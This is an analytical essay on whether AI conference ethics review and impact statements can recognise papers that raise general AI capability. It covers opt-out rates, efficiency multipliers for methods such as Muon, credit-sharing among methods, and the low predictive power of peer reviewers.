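Impact statements also show which harms authors notice, including in papers that no one flagged. The largest collection dates from 2020, the only year NeurIPS required a separate section for them. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) gathered all 1,898 statements from accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors opted out, for example by writing "not applicable".

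Opt-out rates depended heavily on subject. Among papers on optimization, the field that Muon belongs to, 24% opted out, compared with 25% in theory and 2% in applications. The organisers had said that papers on very general work could omit the discussion, so it may be surprising that three quarters of the optimization papers included something anyway.

The statements mostly covered a few familiar subjects. "Privacy", "bias", "fairness", "robustness" and "safety" were among the most common words with a social meaning. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 of the statements closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of that study, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour.

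The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper on GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that showed how much a system could learn to do simply by being larger. Some of the paper's authors worked mainly on the ethical analysis, and the statement was careful, honest and detailed. Although the paper was one of the largest capability contributions of its time, the statement still dealt mainly with energy use and application harms such as misuse and unfairness.

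In 2021, when the section on societal impact was no longer compulsory, only a third of accepted papers discussed the subject. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) studied a sample of 231 of these discussions and found that authors often placed the danger outside their own paper. Some blamed malicious users, who would make deepfakes or spy on people. Others blamed bad data or people who applied the method to the wrong problem. It was also common to say that the paper shared the risks of its whole subfield and added none of its own. One paper on clustering, the sorting of data into groups, said that clustering methods in general have issues with fairness and privacy but that its own work should add no new ones.

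If every author in a subfield argues this way, nobody discusses what the subfield as a whole is bringing about.

Newer evidence supports this. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. One question asks whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work, and in the main track 53% had not. Among those who answered "no" where the checklist called for an explanation, about one in six left it blank. Jinnath and Zhao describe the 53% as dismissing the risks, which slightly overstates the finding, since an author can be aware of a risk and not write about it. They also found papers whose authors answered "yes" but cited a limitations section that covered only technical matters.

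*Lost in Transmission* (NeurIPS 2025) reports no broader impact because it "proposes and analyzes a mathematical model of LLM capability" (an LLM is a large language model). This example deserves little weight, since a theory of what language models cannot do may add nothing to what they can do. But the word "capability" evidently did not prompt the paper's authors to consider its impact.

### What ethics reviewers do with a general method

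General methods sometimes reach ethics review, usually because they involve image generation. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and found that in 14 of them the reviewer remarked that the issue belonged to a larger area of research.

One ethics reviewer wrote that the ethical issues with an image generation paper came entirely from its general topic, not from its algorithm, but thought the paper inherited those issues because it advanced the state of the art. Someone worried about superintelligence would want to make a very similar argument about an optimizer. Another reviewer, on a similar paper, accepted that there were "some ethical considerations when improving state of the art" but decided that this was no reason to reject it, since the concern was not particular to that kind of model.

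Both reviewers saw that progress itself could be an ethical issue, so peer review can raise the concern, but neither could act on it in the paper under review. A third ethics reviewer called a method "very 'upstream'", meaning far removed from any use, and asked for some discussion of its possible applications.

These 96 reviews are a biased sample. They cover accepted papers and a few rejected ones whose authors agreed to release the reviews. The reviews of 215 other rejected papers stayed private, and those may have been harsher.

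### What makes a harm visible

The papers that reviewers and keyword searches pick out usually have several features visible in the text. Most name a use, so the reviewer does not have to guess what someone might do with the work. They involve identifiable victims, such as the people in photographs or the crowdworkers who labelled them. The work could also lead to harm in only a few steps. For instance, one ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 could easily see from a paper on voice conversion how racists might use the software to harass people.

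A problem is also easier to flag when the authors have already broken a rule. A reviewer who notices that a study of human subjects has no ethics-board approval does not need to argue about consequences. The authors can also usually address the problem in the few weeks they have. Two thirds of the ethics reviews that Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read recommended adding material to the paper, and 6% recommended removing something.

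A paper can be flagged without having all of these features. The table compares the three example papers with a hypothetical face recognition paper that uses a withdrawn dataset.

| Feature | Face recognition with a withdrawn dataset | Muon | ScaleRL | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named use | Identifying people | None | None | Repairing software |
| Identifiable victims | The people in the photographs | None | None | Perhaps the owners of the code, and programmers |
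| Short causal path | Yes | No | No | Partly, since a model that repairs code may help someone write malware |
| Rule already broken | Yes | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent, though a reviewer might check licences |
| Remedy the authors can apply | Use other data | None, short of withholding the method | Report the electricity used | Document the licences and restrict access to the model |

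SWE-RL has the most visible harms of the three papers, but only from its applications. If the table covered only capability contributions, SWE-RL's column would look like Muon's. The use would be everything agents do, the victims would be everyone or no one, and the path to harm would depend on many later papers and at least one company's decision to train a much larger model.

The field partly created these features itself. Researchers routinely used Tiny Images until its creators withdrew it, and NeurIPS's list then let reviewers answer a difficult question about consent by looking up a dataset's name. A conference could in principle write a rule about capability too, but reviewers would need something in the paper to check.

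Electricity use has few of the features above. Greenhouse gases harm nobody in particular, each paper's share is tiny, and ordinary training runs break no rule. Yet at least one ethics reviewer in 2021 raised the environmental cost of developing large models, and the NAACL ethics chairs described it as an area with emerging good practice. Authors can calculate and publish how much energy an experiment used, and other researchers can consider this when deciding what to build on. To report a paper's contribution to general capability in the same way, authors would first need a unit for measuring it.

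## How much one paper adds to general capability

Researchers who study AI progress measure a method's contribution to general capability by the training computation it saves. If training a model to a given level of performance takes 100 million processor-hours, and a new optimizer cuts that to 50 million, the optimizer has an efficiency multiplier of 2.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that adopts this optimizer and still uses 100 million hours of computing gets a model that would previously have taken 200 million. Anson Ho explains the idea at length in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development.

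### How researchers measure a multiplier

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier of a new training method A′ relative to an old method A. If a model trained with A on an amount of computation C performs as well as a model trained with A′ on C / f(C), then f(C) is the multiplier of A′ at C. A multiplier of 1.25 means that the new method needs four fifths of the computation for the same performance. Because f can change with C, a method may save a lot in a large training run and very little in a small one.

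To measure a multiplier, researchers change one part of the training recipe, train both versions, and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a language model of only 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input, had a multiplier of 1.17. A newer way of encoding the position of each word had a multiplier of 1.44. The common schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, differed by less than 5%.

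Estimates of yearly progress across the field mostly come from released models. Researchers pick a level of performance and look at how much less computation later models needed to reach it. They often have to guess how much computation a model used because many companies don't publish it.

### How fast efficiency improves

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. People still quote the threefold figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. A later recalculation of the Epoch AI estimate with updated data gave a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

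Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared leading models with later ones that matched them using less computation. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers called this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, found higher rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one combines the data. Its overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

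In the February essay, Ho guessed tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and added that the guess might have been different on another day.

Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with the combinations. Efficiency on fairly easy tests improved 1.57-fold a year.

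The gap has several causes. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, at small scale, with public data. Released models also benefit from better post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Many are distilled, meaning they are trained on the outputs of a larger model, and the usual estimates leave out the computation used for that larger model. Some were probably trained heavily on problems that resemble the tests. A rate of 10 a year therefore includes much that could not be credited to any paper on optimizers, while 1.57 leaves out some of the most important recent work.

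### From a multiplier to days

A multiplier becomes easier to interpret as time. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. A new method with multiplier m gives the field at once what it would otherwise have reached when g^t = m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

For g = 3, a 5% gain (m = 1.05) equals 0.0488 / 1.0986 = 0.044 years of progress, or about 16 days. About 22 such gains make up one year's progress. The table compares g = 3 with the slow rate from the small experiments, rounded to 1.6, and with Ho's guess of 10.

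| Gain from the method | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| 1.3-fold | 6.7 months | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Twofold | 18 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

A given method saves less time when the field moves faster. The examples below use g = 3 because it lies between the low and high estimates. Using g = 10 instead would roughly halve the time saved in each example.

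The times in the table are how long algorithmic progress alone would take to produce the same gain. But companies also keep buying more computers, and according to the *International AI Safety Report*, training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 5% gain lets developers reach a given level of effective compute less than a week sooner, and a twofold gain about three months sooner.

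Even these smaller figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the leading developers adopt the method in full, that nobody else would have found it, and that its gain multiplies with the gains from all other methods.

### Adoption

A method speeds up progress in the most capable systems only if a leading developer uses it. If only the fifth-place developer adopts it, that company catches up a little but the frontier doesn't move. If leading developers adopt it late, the whole benefit comes later.

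Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that developers of large models had hardly used any of the many published optimizers with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Muon is the main exception. Moonshot AI used a variant for Kimi K2, and according to PyTorch, Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

A leading company may also have the method already. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that every frontier company regularly discovers compute multipliers, which are methods that get more out of the same computing power. Amodei put the small ones at about 1.2x, the medium ones at about 2x and the rare large ones at about 10x. Companies keep many of these methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a published method is new to the companies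 that could do most with it.

### When someone else would have found it

Suppose a group publishes an optimizer with a multiplier of 2, worth 7.6 months by the formula, three months before a rival group would have published the same idea. During those three months, developers can train models they would otherwise have had to wait for, and each model arrives at most three months early. A system due five years later arrives on the same day whether or not the first group published, because everyone would have had the optimizer by then anyway.

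So rediscovery can reduce the direct effect on a distant danger to zero. The remaining effect is indirect, since other researchers can start building on the optimizer three months sooner and may publish their follow-up work up to three months sooner.

Muon had close substitutes. Wen and colleagues compared it with two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, that also treat a layer's adjustments as a matrix. On models of up to about 520 million parameters, all three were roughly 1.3 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW. Kron builds on work published in 2018. If Jordan and colleagues had never posted Muon, developers who wanted a faster optimizer could have tried Soap or Kron, though adoption might have been slower.

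In the same month that Wen and colleagues published their comparison of optimizers, Semenov and colleagues published one on much the same question, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently, with two improved versions of AdamW ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the difference comes largely from the amount of data each group fed the model per adjustment, and partly from tuning.

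AI agents may shorten the time before a finding is rediscovered. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes letting two coding agents search for a better optimizer setup for two weeks. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. That is only a 2% gain, but the agents used processors that would otherwise have been idle.

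An author can reasonably defend a capability paper by pointing out that another group would soon have published the same idea. But that group could use the same defence. If neither published, and nobody else had the idea, the field would wait the full 7.6 months.

### Whether gains multiply

If one method has a multiplier of 2 and another has a multiplier of 3, people usually assume that together they give 6. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring several improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate figures for all the improvements between an older kind of network and a modern one gave 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

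Patel and Han report that gains from better data and better models are mostly independent, since adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the efficiency gains they report overlap considerably. From 2019 to 2025, better data alone raised efficiency 12-fold and better models alone raised it 3.7-fold. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over the six years.

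Papers that each claim a 10% gain therefore probably produce a smaller combined gain than their claims imply. Anyone who calculated the yearly rate g by multiplying published claims would also overestimate it.

### Cheap experiments behind large models

The gains could have come from a few big discoveries or many small ones. To investigate this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation researchers used to develop each one.

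About half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half could have been developed on eight H100 processors, a common type of AI chip. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, used a single machine with eight older processors. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model.

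These figures underestimate the computation each innovation took. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced it, not failed attempts or the later, larger tests that persuaded companies to use it. The list also excludes secret methods and post-training. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, so discoveries that need little computation may become rarer.

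Barnett did not estimate how much each innovation improved efficiency, but suggested it as future work. Still, a conference that exempted papers with small experiments would have let through about half of this list.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues point to a few big discoveries to explain gains in the efficiency of language models. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies that these models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach's team tested the best-known improvements on small models, those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

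They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In the time formula with g = 3, the same invention is worth 1.9 years at the first loss and 3.1 years at the second.

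They extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. Together the two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying.

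The largest models in the experiment had about 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates from them to training runs thousands of times larger. Changing the difference in slope between the two kinds of network by a quarter moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the small experiments. The finding that some methods help more at larger scale is better supported than the 88% figure.

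It also makes yearly progress harder to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing new and keeps training the same modern kind of model with more and more computation. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale, while its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers does not improve. Its g is therefore either 1.63 or 1, depending on the comparison.

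In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two. In this version, better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them, so a paper with a much better algorithm may add nothing when it appears and a great deal when someone builds a larger data centre.

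Reviewers have trouble judging methods of this kind. Most authors can afford only small experiments, which may show a modest gain from a method that later proves very important.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Each record comes with its code and training logs, so outsiders can study how the gains accumulated. Muon first appeared as the contest's third record.

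METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the history of the training-time records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Spread evenly, that is about 4.6% per record, so a typical record is close to the 5% gain in the table, worth about two weeks at g = 3.

METR sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow changes, such as upgrading the PyTorch software or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones that took some expertise together accounted for about 21-fold of the speedup. One contributor gained 30% just by switching to a newly released software tool. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7-fold, adapted techniques gave 3.0-fold, and techniques invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold. METR used an AI coding assistant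 to help with the sorting, and another analyst might classify the records differently.

Hans Gundlach studied the same records in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The contest's starting code reproduced a model from 2019, so Gundlach spread the gain over seven years and got an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year, with the data and model size fixed. Most of the saving came from doing fewer calculations rather than running them faster. The gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters looked similar, though slightly smaller.

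The contest rewards even tricks that work only at its own scale, and Keller Jordan, its founder, has said that some are unlikely to help larger models. Contestants also started with the Transformer, and the contest has added nothing as important. Its results therefore don't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' finding, because many small changes can improve a design at a given size while a few larger ones determine how much the field gains from scaling up.

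Peer review covers only part of this work. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a blog post about a later run of records, notes that contributors had published many of the improvements only in the contest's code repository. Conference reviewers therefore had no chance to flag them.

### What Muon is worth

The measured gain from the Muon optimizer varies widely, even though its effect should be easy to isolate because it does a single job and developers can swap it for AdamW.

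According to PyTorch, Muon was 35% faster than AdamW in the speedrun and about 25% faster on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's report implies a multiplier of about 2. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.11 to 1.18. Wen and colleagues found a multiplier of about 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion.

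With g = 3, a multiplier of 1.1 corresponds to one month and a multiplier of 2 to 7.6 months. Specialists' estimates of Muon's contribution therefore differ by a factor of more than seven, even though it is one of the most closely studied optimizers in the field.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well researchers tuned AdamW for the comparison. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast in a widely copied recipe. Anyone who compared a new optimizer with the untuned recipe could find a twofold gain that had little to do with the optimizer.

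Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured this effect for a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as training goes on. The variant had a multiplier of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned each version separately. Under the time formula, those multipliers correspond to 4.6 months and 10 days. The remaining gain was real, since the variant outperformed the baseline in all four repeated trials at the smallest size. The gain also grew with model size, but the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

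Researchers also disagree because they hold different things equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon did better in all 20 paired comparisons when both optimizers saw the same amount of data. When they got the same training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues put that overhead at under 10% with better software, so improving the code could change the result even if the method stayed the same.

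These experiments don't establish how well Muon works at the scale that matters most for dangerous capabilities. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of optimizers like Muon shrinks as models grow, but the largest model they tested had 1.2 billion parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion, and it would be unwise to extend the trend by a factor of about 600.

### What ScaleRL and SWE-RL are worth

For ScaleRL, the recipe for reinforcement learning, a single multiplier may not exist. Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off at a ceiling A, and two recipes can have different ceilings. Solving their formula for the computation C needed to reach a success rate R gives

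C = C_mid × [(A − R₀) / (R − R₀) − 1]^(−1/B)

In an invented example, two recipes both start at a 20% success rate, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours. The old recipe has a ceiling of 60% and the new one a ceiling of 70%. To reach 40%, the old recipe needs 10,000 hours and the new one about 6,700, a multiplier of 1.5. To reach 55%, they need 70,000 and about 23,300 hours, a multiplier of 3. At 60%, the old recipe would need unlimited computation, so the multiplier is infinite. The multiplier a reviewer calculates therefore depends on the target they choose.

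The ScaleRL paper's other contribution, the forecast from short runs, speeds up other people's research, so it raises g instead of adding its own multiplier. If it sped up all algorithmic progress by 1%, the field would gain three to four days a year for as long as the effect lasted. To measure this, we would need to know how quickly other groups would have found better methods without the forecast.

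SWE-RL improves general capability by an amount that depends on which tasks count. Researchers can measure how many more software problems the trained model solves. To turn that into a multiplier, they would also have to train larger models to find out how much extra pretraining gives the same improvement. The multiplier would be different for translation or medical questions, where training on code repositories might help very little. A figure for general capability would be an average over many kinds of task, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

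According to Epoch AI's essay, companies publish too little about the computation they spend on post-training to work out a trend. Ho lists estimated gains for individual post-training methods, mostly between 5-fold and 30-fold, and about 10-fold for the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. These rough estimates suggest that a successful paper on agent training could add far more to general capability than one on an optimizer.

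Some contributions add capability without saving computation. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design mattered because it made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. The blog post on LLM progress makes a similar point about tools and about long context windows, which let a model work with more text at once. For an agent that has to work for days, tools and long context may matter more than reducing the computation used in training.

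### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect measurements, there would be no single correct way to divide a shared gain among the papers behind it. Suppose methods A and B each have a multiplier of 1.5 when used alone. Because they partly fix the same problem, their combined multiplier is only 1.6 instead of 2.25. In the table, which again uses g = 3, each method gets credit for what it adds when developers adopt it.

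| Order of adoption | Credit to A | Credit to B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.5 (4.4 months) | 1.07 (3 weeks) | 1.6 (5.1 months) |
| B, then A | 1.07 (3 weeks) | 1.5 (4.4 months) | 1.6 (5.1 months) |

The methods are equally good, but the first gets about six times as much credit as the second.

A reviewer might instead ask how much time the field would lose if one of the papers did not exist. Without A, developers would still have B and a multiplier of 1.5, so they would lose three weeks. They would also lose three weeks without B. Each group could correctly tell the conference that its paper brought progress forward by only three weeks. Those estimates add up to six weeks, but without either paper the field would be five months behind.

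Muon and Soap overlap almost completely, because developers normally choose one optimizer for a given set of weights. If each has a multiplier of 1.3, the two together also have a multiplier of 1.3. Removing either one alone causes no delay, while removing both delays progress by 2.9 months.

When components suit each other, removing them one at a time can also credit them with more than their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer, one at a time, with their older equivalents. Multiplying the losses together gave an estimated combined gain of 3.55-fold. But when they replaced all four at once, they measured only a 1.33-fold difference, or 2.7-fold by another reading of the data. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

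The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages each contributor's credit over every order in which the contributors could be added. In the example, it gives A and B about 2.6 months each. To calculate it for real methods, researchers would have to train a model with every combination, and Barnett's 36 innovations have about 69 billion. For a reviewer deciding whether to hold back paper A when B is already public, the relevant figure would still be three weeks.

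## Whether reviewers can tell in advance which papers will matter

Once several groups have trained large models with a method such as Muon, researchers can measure roughly how much it contributed. Reviewers read a paper long before that, usually with only the authors' small experiments as evidence. A reviewer who flags a paper for raising general capability is therefore predicting that other people will adopt the method and that it will keep working on larger models.

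Some evidence of how well reviewers predict a paper's influence is public. NeurIPS has twice tested whether separate committees reach the same decision on the same papers, and researchers have compared review scores with the papers' later influence.

### How far two committees agree about quality

In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees review 166 of its submissions. They disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%), and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 program chairs, estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

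The 2021 experiment in which committees rarely agreed about ethics flags repeated this one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers (203 of 882). Two committees that accepted papers by lottery at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

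Finding large capability contributions means picking out a few exceptional papers, and the committees did this badly. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee singled out, the other committee rejected 26. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, because the chairs also pick talks that will interest a broad audience. In a survey at the same conference, people who had written several papers together also disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

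Nobody has run a third experiment of this kind, but in *The Review Lottery* (2026), Feilian Huang fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public scores from 2017 to 2025 and simulated pairs of committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The model probably overstates reviewers' consistency. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 22% disagreement for 2021, while the NeurIPS experiment found 27% by the same measure.

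Reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the 2021 reviews into separate claims and found that only a third of one committee's claims also came up in the other's reviews. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise.

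Better agreement between reviewers would not by itself show that they can tell which papers will matter. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

### Review scores and later influence

To check the reviewers' judgment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers and measured the correlation between review scores and citations. A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together exactly. Among accepted papers it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. So reviewers had some ability to spot weak papers, but among the papers they accepted, a higher score did not predict more citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

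A quality score mixes rigour, clarity and importance, so it may be an unfair test of whether reviewers can predict impact. But in 2014 NeurIPS also asked reviewers whether each paper could have a major impact or was incremental, which is close to the judgement a capability flag would require. Their answers correlated at 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27, about half the figure for quality scores. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers.

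Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a study from July 2026, asked a similar question about all 36,113 papers in a public record of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Huang defined a catalyst as a paper whose descendants measurably redirect later research. To find such papers, a program follows chains of citations and learns two vectors (lists of numbers) for each paper. The vector p represents the research that led up to the paper, and f represents the research that followed it. The paper's score is

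Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, and it rises as the later research departs from the earlier research. To check the score, Huang compared the most-cited 2% of papers with the rest. A paper from the top 2% outscored a randomly chosen other paper 83% of the time, so the score carries some information about influence.

Δ was almost unrelated to review scores. The correlation between Δ and a paper's average review score was −0.003, and the correlation between Δ and the spread of the paper's scores was −0.005. The average Δ was 0.760 for accepted papers and 0.762 for rejected ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the top tenth.

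These results are weaker evidence against reviewers than they look. Huang counted only citations from one ICLR paper to another and could score only 22,302 of the papers. A method that every AI company used but few ICLR authors cited would look unimportant. Individual scores also change with how the program samples citations, and that noise pushes any correlation toward zero. The table of correlations lists only accepted papers as its sample. If that is right, the review scores covered a narrow range, which would also hide a relationship. The comparison of accepted and rejected papers does not have this problem.

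Huang's category of catalyst is also very broad. Its several overlapping types together cover 22% of all submissions. For example, a paper is a "topic initiator" if its topic's share of the conference at least doubles afterwards. That formula uses only the topic and the year, so every paper on the topic that year qualifies.

More importantly, a paper can raise general capability without redirecting research. An optimizer that halves the cost of training may leave everyone working on the same problems as before, and it would get a low Δ. One ICLR prize-winner, on the mathematics behind image generators, ranked in the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to what came before it. Huang also found that the papers reviewers most overrated relative to Δ were on subjects such as video generation, vision transformers and diffusion models. Work on these subjects contributed a lot to what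 AI systems can do, so the reviewers' enthusiasm may have been more justified than Δ suggests.

The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that reviewers cannot recognise capability contributions. The 0.16 correlation from 2014 is more relevant because NeurIPS had asked those reviewers about impact, and it shows they had only a slight ability to predict impact.

### What reviewers could have known about three famous methods

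*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, was mainly about machine translation. It reported better English–German translations than any earlier system, with much less training, and a good result on parsing sentences. A careful reviewer could have seen that it was important for translation. The authors hoped to apply the design to images and audio, but they had not trained a very large Transformer on general text. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so the most important evidence did not exist when the paper was reviewed.

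Adam, the optimizer that became the default for training neural networks, appeared in a preprint in late 2014 with tests on small models. The paper included a proof that the method converges, and in 2018 other researchers showed the proof was wrong. A reviewer who had caught the mistake would have had a good reason to mark down one of the most useful papers in the field.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. The name comes from *Tülu 3*, a November 2024 report from the Allen Institute for AI that described a full post-training recipe. The technique was one stage of the recipe and brought modest gains. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that relied heavily on the same idea, and the technique soon became a standard part of training. A well-informed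 reviewer might have predicted this, since OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason.

So at least one of the three was partly foreseeable. But these examples were chosen in hindsight. A reviewer in 2014 would have seen many optimizer papers with good results on small models, and most of them had little lasting effect. Even recently, developers of large models have adopted hardly any of the published alternatives to AdamW. A reviewer who predicted that each new one would make no difference would nearly always have been right.

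### Rare papers and false flags

Suppose a conference receives 30,000 submissions, somewhat more than ICML received in 2026, and 60 of them will matter for general capability. Suppose also that its reviewers forecast well, flagging 70% of the papers that will matter and only 10% of the rest. They would flag 42 of the 60 important papers and 2,994 of the other 29,940, so only 1.4% of the 3,036 flagged papers will matter.

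The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Papers that matter | Share of these flagged | Share of the rest flagged | Papers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 10% | 3,036 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 100% | 10% | 3,054 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 70% | 1% | 341 | 12% |
| 60 | 70% | 0.14% | 84 | 50% |
| 600 | 70% | 10% | 3,360 | 12.5% |
| 600 | 70% | 1% | 714 | 59% |
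| 3,000 | 70% | 10% | 4,800 | 44% |

Catching every important paper barely helps, because nearly all the flags come from the unimportant ones. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is right = (papers that matter / papers that do not) × (share of the first flagged / share of the second flagged)

In the first row, the odds that a flagged paper matters are (60 / 29,940) × (0.70 / 0.10), or 7 to 499. For a flagged paper to be as likely to matter as not, reviewers would have to be 499 times as likely to flag a paper that matters as one that does not. For comparison, when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, each was about four times as likely to choose a paper for a talk or spotlight if the other had chosen it.

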